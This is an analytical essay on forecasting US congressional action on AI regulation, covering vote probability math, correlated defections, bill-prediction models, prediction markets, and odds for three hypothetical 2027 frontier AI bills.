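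Nobody has published likelihood ratios for AI provisions, so a forecaster has to estimate them. The best starting point is how often a member has attacked a provision and then voted to keep it when she had the choice. The old whip counts are a rougher guide, useful here mainly as a warning that many members not counted as supporting the leaders end up voting with them.

### Six announced opponents

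The next step is to turn each senator's chance of voting for the amendment into the chance that it passes. Suppose the Senate has 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, all the Democrats oppose both a bill and its AI provision, and six Republicans have announced that they oppose the provision. As with the 2025 budget bill, four Republican defections are enough to pass an amendment removing the provision or to defeat the whole bill.

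If each of the six follows through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least four do is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The three terms are the chances that exactly four, exactly five and all six follow through. At p = 0.6 they are 0.31, 0.19 and 0.05.

| Vote | Chance that each of the six defects | Chance that at least four do |
|---|---|---|
| Strike amendment | 0.4 | 0.18 |
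| Strike amendment | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Strike amendment | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| The whole bill | 0.1 | 0.001 |

These inputs are illustrative too. Given the same six announcements, the strike amendment could be anywhere from likely to fail to almost certain to pass, depending on how many of the six legislators mean what they said. The announcements barely threaten the bill itself in any of the three cases.

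If p is 0.6 and the bill has a 95% chance of becoming law for other reasons, the provision has a 43% chance of becoming law when senators can vote on it separately and a 95% chance when they can't. A forecaster who gives a separate vote a 50% chance should put the provision at about 69%. In this example, learning whether there will be a separate vote would change the forecast more than learning whether a seventh senator dislikes the provision.

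If each opponent has a 60% chance of voting to strike the provision, adding a seventh opponent to the original six raises the chance of striking it from 54% to 71%. If the sponsor instead wins over one of the six, the chance falls to 34%. This is why sponsors concentrate on whichever opponent has the most specific complaint, as Ted Cruz did with Marsha Blackburn.

The other 47 Republicans have said nothing, and each may have only a 2% chance of voting to strike. Together they still raise the chance that the amendment passes from 54% to 75%, because three announced opponents and one unexpected vote are enough. A forecaster who counts only announced opponents will underestimate the chance that strike amendments pass when most senators haven't thought about the provision.

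### When senators move together

The calculation so far assumes that each senator decides independently. In practice, the same event often moves several of them, such as the president endorsing a compromise or the child safety groups rejecting it. If the groups reject it, every senator who was relying on them has to reconsider.

Suppose a compromise has an even chance of holding. If it holds, each of the six opponents votes to strike with probability 0.3. If it collapses, each does so with probability 0.9. Each opponent's overall probability of voting to strike is still 0.6.

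| Outcome among the six | Independent votes | Linked votes |
|---|---|---|
| At most one votes to strike | 4% | 21% |
| At least four do, so the amendment passes | 54% | 53% |
| All six do | 5% | 27% |

The chance that the amendment passes hardly changes, but lopsided results become much more common. The forecast also becomes more sensitive to news. On the day the compromise collapses, the chance of striking the provision rises from 53% to 98%, even though no senator has made a new statement.

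Links between votes change estimates near zero much more. With independent votes, the six senators had a 0.1% chance of defeating the bill. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a general revolt, in which each senator votes against the bill with probability 0.55, and that without a revolt each does so with probability 0.05. Each senator's overall chance of voting against the bill is still 0.1, but the chance that the bill fails is now 4.4%, about 35 times higher. Any forecast below 1% that depends on several people acting independently is therefore suspect.

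The 99–1 vote in 2025 is an extreme case of linked votes, since most Republicans joined a side that had already won.

### Models that predict bills and votes

Some of these steps can be estimated from data. *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (Gerrish and Blei, 2011) placed legislators and bills on a common political scale and used the words in a new bill to predict each member's vote. Its predictions were right on roughly nine votes in ten across 12 years of data, but high accuracy is easier to reach because members vote yes on most bills that get a roll call. This accuracy is also too low for close votes, since even a model that predicts 95 of 100 senators correctly can get the outcome wrong when four votes decide it.

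In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (2012), Tae Yano, Noah Smith and John Wilkerson predicted whether bills would survive committee, where most die. They started with facts about the sponsor and the committee, such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party and sits on the committee. Adding the words of the bill reduced prediction errors significantly, so a bill's subject helps predict its survival even after accounting for who sponsored it.

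John Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017) predicts whether bills will become law. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, 2,513 did, or about 3.6%. Nay trained his models on earlier Congresses and tested them on the next one, which is close to real forecasting. When a bill was new, facts about its sponsor and circumstances predicted its fate better than its text did. With the latest version of each bill, the text predicted better. One plausible reason is that committees mostly spend time rewriting bills they intend to pass. Combining the two kinds of information always worked best.

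These models are most useful for starting estimates. They predict outcomes for individual bills, so they miss provisions that become law inside other bills, and they don't use what leaders say about the schedule. Gerrish and Blei's predictions apply only to bills that get a recorded vote, and for most AI bills the main uncertainty is whether they will get one.

More recent work uses large language models to simulate votes. In *Political Actor Agent*, Hao Li, Ruoyuan Gong and Hao Jiang (2025) had a language model play individual House members. They reported better accuracy than earlier methods on votes from 2021 to 2024, along with readable reasons for each vote. Some of those roll calls may have been in the model's training data, so the test could overstate how well the method would predict future votes. The reasons, like legislators' own position-taking, can also be persuasive without having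 caused the vote.

Language models have quickly become better at general forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark of open questions, found that the best human forecasters still outperformed models and projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. A forecaster in 2027 can therefore expect a strong model to provide a second opinion worth taking seriously. A model can also read a 2,000-page final text in minutes and find a rider under an unfamiliar heading, which would have been very useful with the CLOUD Act in 2018.

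### What prediction markets add

Markets and forecasting sites have covered too few AI bills for anyone to judge their accuracy. Forecasts about legislation can also look accurate simply because most bills fail. Accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

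Take 100 bills, of which three become law.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gives every bill 24% | 0.073 |
| Gives every bill 0% | 0.030 |
| Gives every bill 3% | 0.029 |
| Gives the three winners 60% and the rest 2% | 0.005 |

A forecaster could earn an excellent-looking score of 0.03 by knowing only how rarely bills pass. A better way to judge a platform is to compare its score with that of someone who gave the base rate every time, using forecasts made weeks before the decisive vote. The platforms' final forecasts on the 2025 ban were made too close to the vote to use in this comparison.

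Thin trading is another problem. In a play-money market as small as Manifold's on preemption, one confident trader can set the price. Real money gives traders a better reason to be right, but real-money prices can overstate the chances of unlikely bills. Suppose a contract pays $1 in two years if a bill does not become law. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere won't pay more than about 92 cents for it, even if she is sure the bill will fail. The price can therefore imply a 7% or 8% chance of the bill becoming law when no trader thinks it is that likely. This problem is smaller in markets that pay interest on traders' money.

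A question's wording can matter more than either problem. "Will the FRONTIER Act become law?" could mean the July 2026 bill or the revised version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, so a question tied to that bill number will almost certainly resolve no, even if Trahan's proposal becomes law a year later under a new number.

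Questions about a bill's content can also be ambiguous. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June 2026 draft from which the bill grew with the California and New York laws. The draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws use revenue only to define *large* developers. The draft also counted some incidents that had harmed nobody, which the state laws would not. Someone who asked whether Congress would "match California's law" would have had to decide which of these differences mattered.

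The probability that Congress will pass any AI bill can be much higher than the probability that it will pass a particular one. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by September 2026. If there were 40 bills and each had an independent 3% chance of passing, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would pass. The bills' chances are not independent, but a forecaster can still be very confident that a particular bill will fail while expecting Congress to pass some AI law.

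### Three frontier AI bills in 2027

Three bills are the leading proposals for regulating frontier AI, the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
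| Who checks the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and it could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. It is still a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. All three need to be introduced anew in the next Congress, which sits from January 2027 to January 2029.

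**The House.** Republican leaders were the main obstacle in 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. That week, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A public appeal for a vote usually means that leaders have not agreed to hold one, so the September appeal was, if anything, a reason to lower the estimate for 2026.

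In January the Democrats, Trahan and Beyer's party, will set the House schedule. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, put the possible Democratic total as high as 261 seats, enough to lose 43 votes and still pass a bill. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver on AI. She has wanted a bill all along, so her argument is little new evidence about the Democratic leaders who will decide when the House votes.

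Democrats may also disagree about what to pass. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the new majority to fracture because so many different kinds of Democrats won. The theory of conditional party government holds that members give leaders more power when they agree with each other, which implies that leaders of a fractured majority would be less willing to force a strong bill through. A House majority of more than 40 seats makes some bill likely, but not necessarily any of these three.

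Chuck Schumer will control the Senate floor as majority leader. With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and one more for each Democrat who votes no.

Josh Hawley is one Republican senator who might support the SAFE AI Act. In September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). His support for that bill is good evidence that he would consider another one, but weaker evidence that he would vote for it. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, sits in the House and can help the bill reach 60 votes in the Senate only by making it easier for a Republican senator to join.

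Republicans who might accept federal rules have usually wanted them to replace state ones. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three new bills keep the power to block models but drop the override. If enough Republicans still insist on the override, Democrats will have to choose between a weaker bill and none.

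The views of Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, also matter. Her October 2026 plan calls for enforceable federal standards and an independent audit of each covered model before release (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). The plan is closer to the MONITOR Act than to the FRONTIER Act, which has no binding standards. Cantwell may prefer to write her own bill, in which case Schiff's ideas could become law under her name.

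In September 2026 Trump announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Taken alone, the accord and Vance's remarks point toward a veto.

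But the White House has since moved closer to regulation. One of its bodies, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. As with the chip controls, that would make it awkward for Trump to oppose the bill. His objection may depend on state laws, because he has asked for a single federal standard since 2025 and none of the three bills provides one.

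To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 29 in the House, so an override adds little to the total probability of enactment. But if the bill has already won 60 votes in the Senate, the president is more likely to sign it than his general remarks suggest, because at least four Republicans would have agreed to it by then and would probably have asked what he would accept.

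Congress could also attach the AI rules to a larger bill, such as the 2027 or 2028 defense bill or a spending bill, which would make them harder for the president to veto. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*, notes that the election gives Democrats more power in spending negotiations, but leaders would have to be willing to give up something else for the AI rules. Reconciliation is much less promising because the Byrd rule would probably remove safety standards.

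The table combines these steps for a broad question, whether Congress will enact binding safety rules for frontier AI developers by January 3, 2029. Its ranges are judgments.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The House passes such a bill | 70% | 90% |
| The Senate passes it and the chambers agree on a text | 30% | 50% |
| The president lets it become law, or Congress overrides him | 50% | 75% |
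| All three | about 10% | 34% |
| A larger bill carries the rules, if that route fails | 8% | 20% |
| Either route | 18% | 47% |

A reasonable single estimate is about 30%. That is far above the rate for an ordinary bill, because a large majority wants to act on the subject and the president has accepted some outside review. The Senate step matters most, since raising the Senate probability from 30% to 50% changes the result much more than any realistic disagreement about the House.

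Narrower outcomes are much less likely. The three bills compete with each other, and leaders will probably merge parts of them or write something new, so each bill's chance of becoming law on its own is well below 10%. The revised FRONTIER Act may have the best chance, since it requires the least of companies and might still win back Jay Obernolte. The chance of a law that both lets the government block models and leaves every stronger state law in force is probably also below 10%, because the obvious way to get the blocking power is to give up the protection for state laws.

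Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Congress would have to enact it by the end of June 2027 for its main rules to apply before 2029. The bill is therefore much more likely to pass than to put government evaluators inside AI companies by the end of 2028.

### What should change the estimate

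Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, its Republican sponsor, praised it for leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards. If either sponsor starts describing the state provisions as negotiable, that would be more informative than another speech about the dangers of AI.

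| Observation | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Four or more Republican senators cosponsor the same bill | Raises the Senate step a lot |
| Cantwell introduces a bill with a senior Republican | Raises the Senate step a lot, and lowers the odds of the three existing titles |
| A House committee schedules a markup of one bill | Raises the odds of that text, but the overall odds only slightly |
| Sponsors agree to override some state laws | Raises the Senate and president steps, and lowers the odds that stronger state laws survive |
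| The White House formally threatens a veto | Lowers the president step a lot, unless it lists changes that sponsors could accept |
| Both chambers' defense bills contain similar AI rules | Raises the larger-bill route a lot |
| Schumer promises a vote without a date | Changes little, given his unkept promise on the 2022 antitrust bill |
| Sponsors publish another letter or hold a news conference | Changes almost nothing |

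A serious AI accident could raise the probability of every step at once, which is one reason not to treat the steps as independent. It could also split the parties over whom to blame. A forecaster shouldn't try to estimate the size of these effects in advance, beyond keeping the upper end of the probability range fairly high.

Inaction in 2027 should lower the estimate only a little, because most laws pass in a Congress's second year. If a frontier AI law has a 30% chance of passing over the two years, and 12% of that chance falls in the first year, as in the last complete Congress, the chance is still about 27% if none has passed by January 2028. The lack of a Senate bill with Republican sponsors by then would be a better reason to lower the estimate. By the fall of 2028, a proposal that no committee has marked up would depend almost entirely on being attached to one of the year's last defense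 or spending bills.
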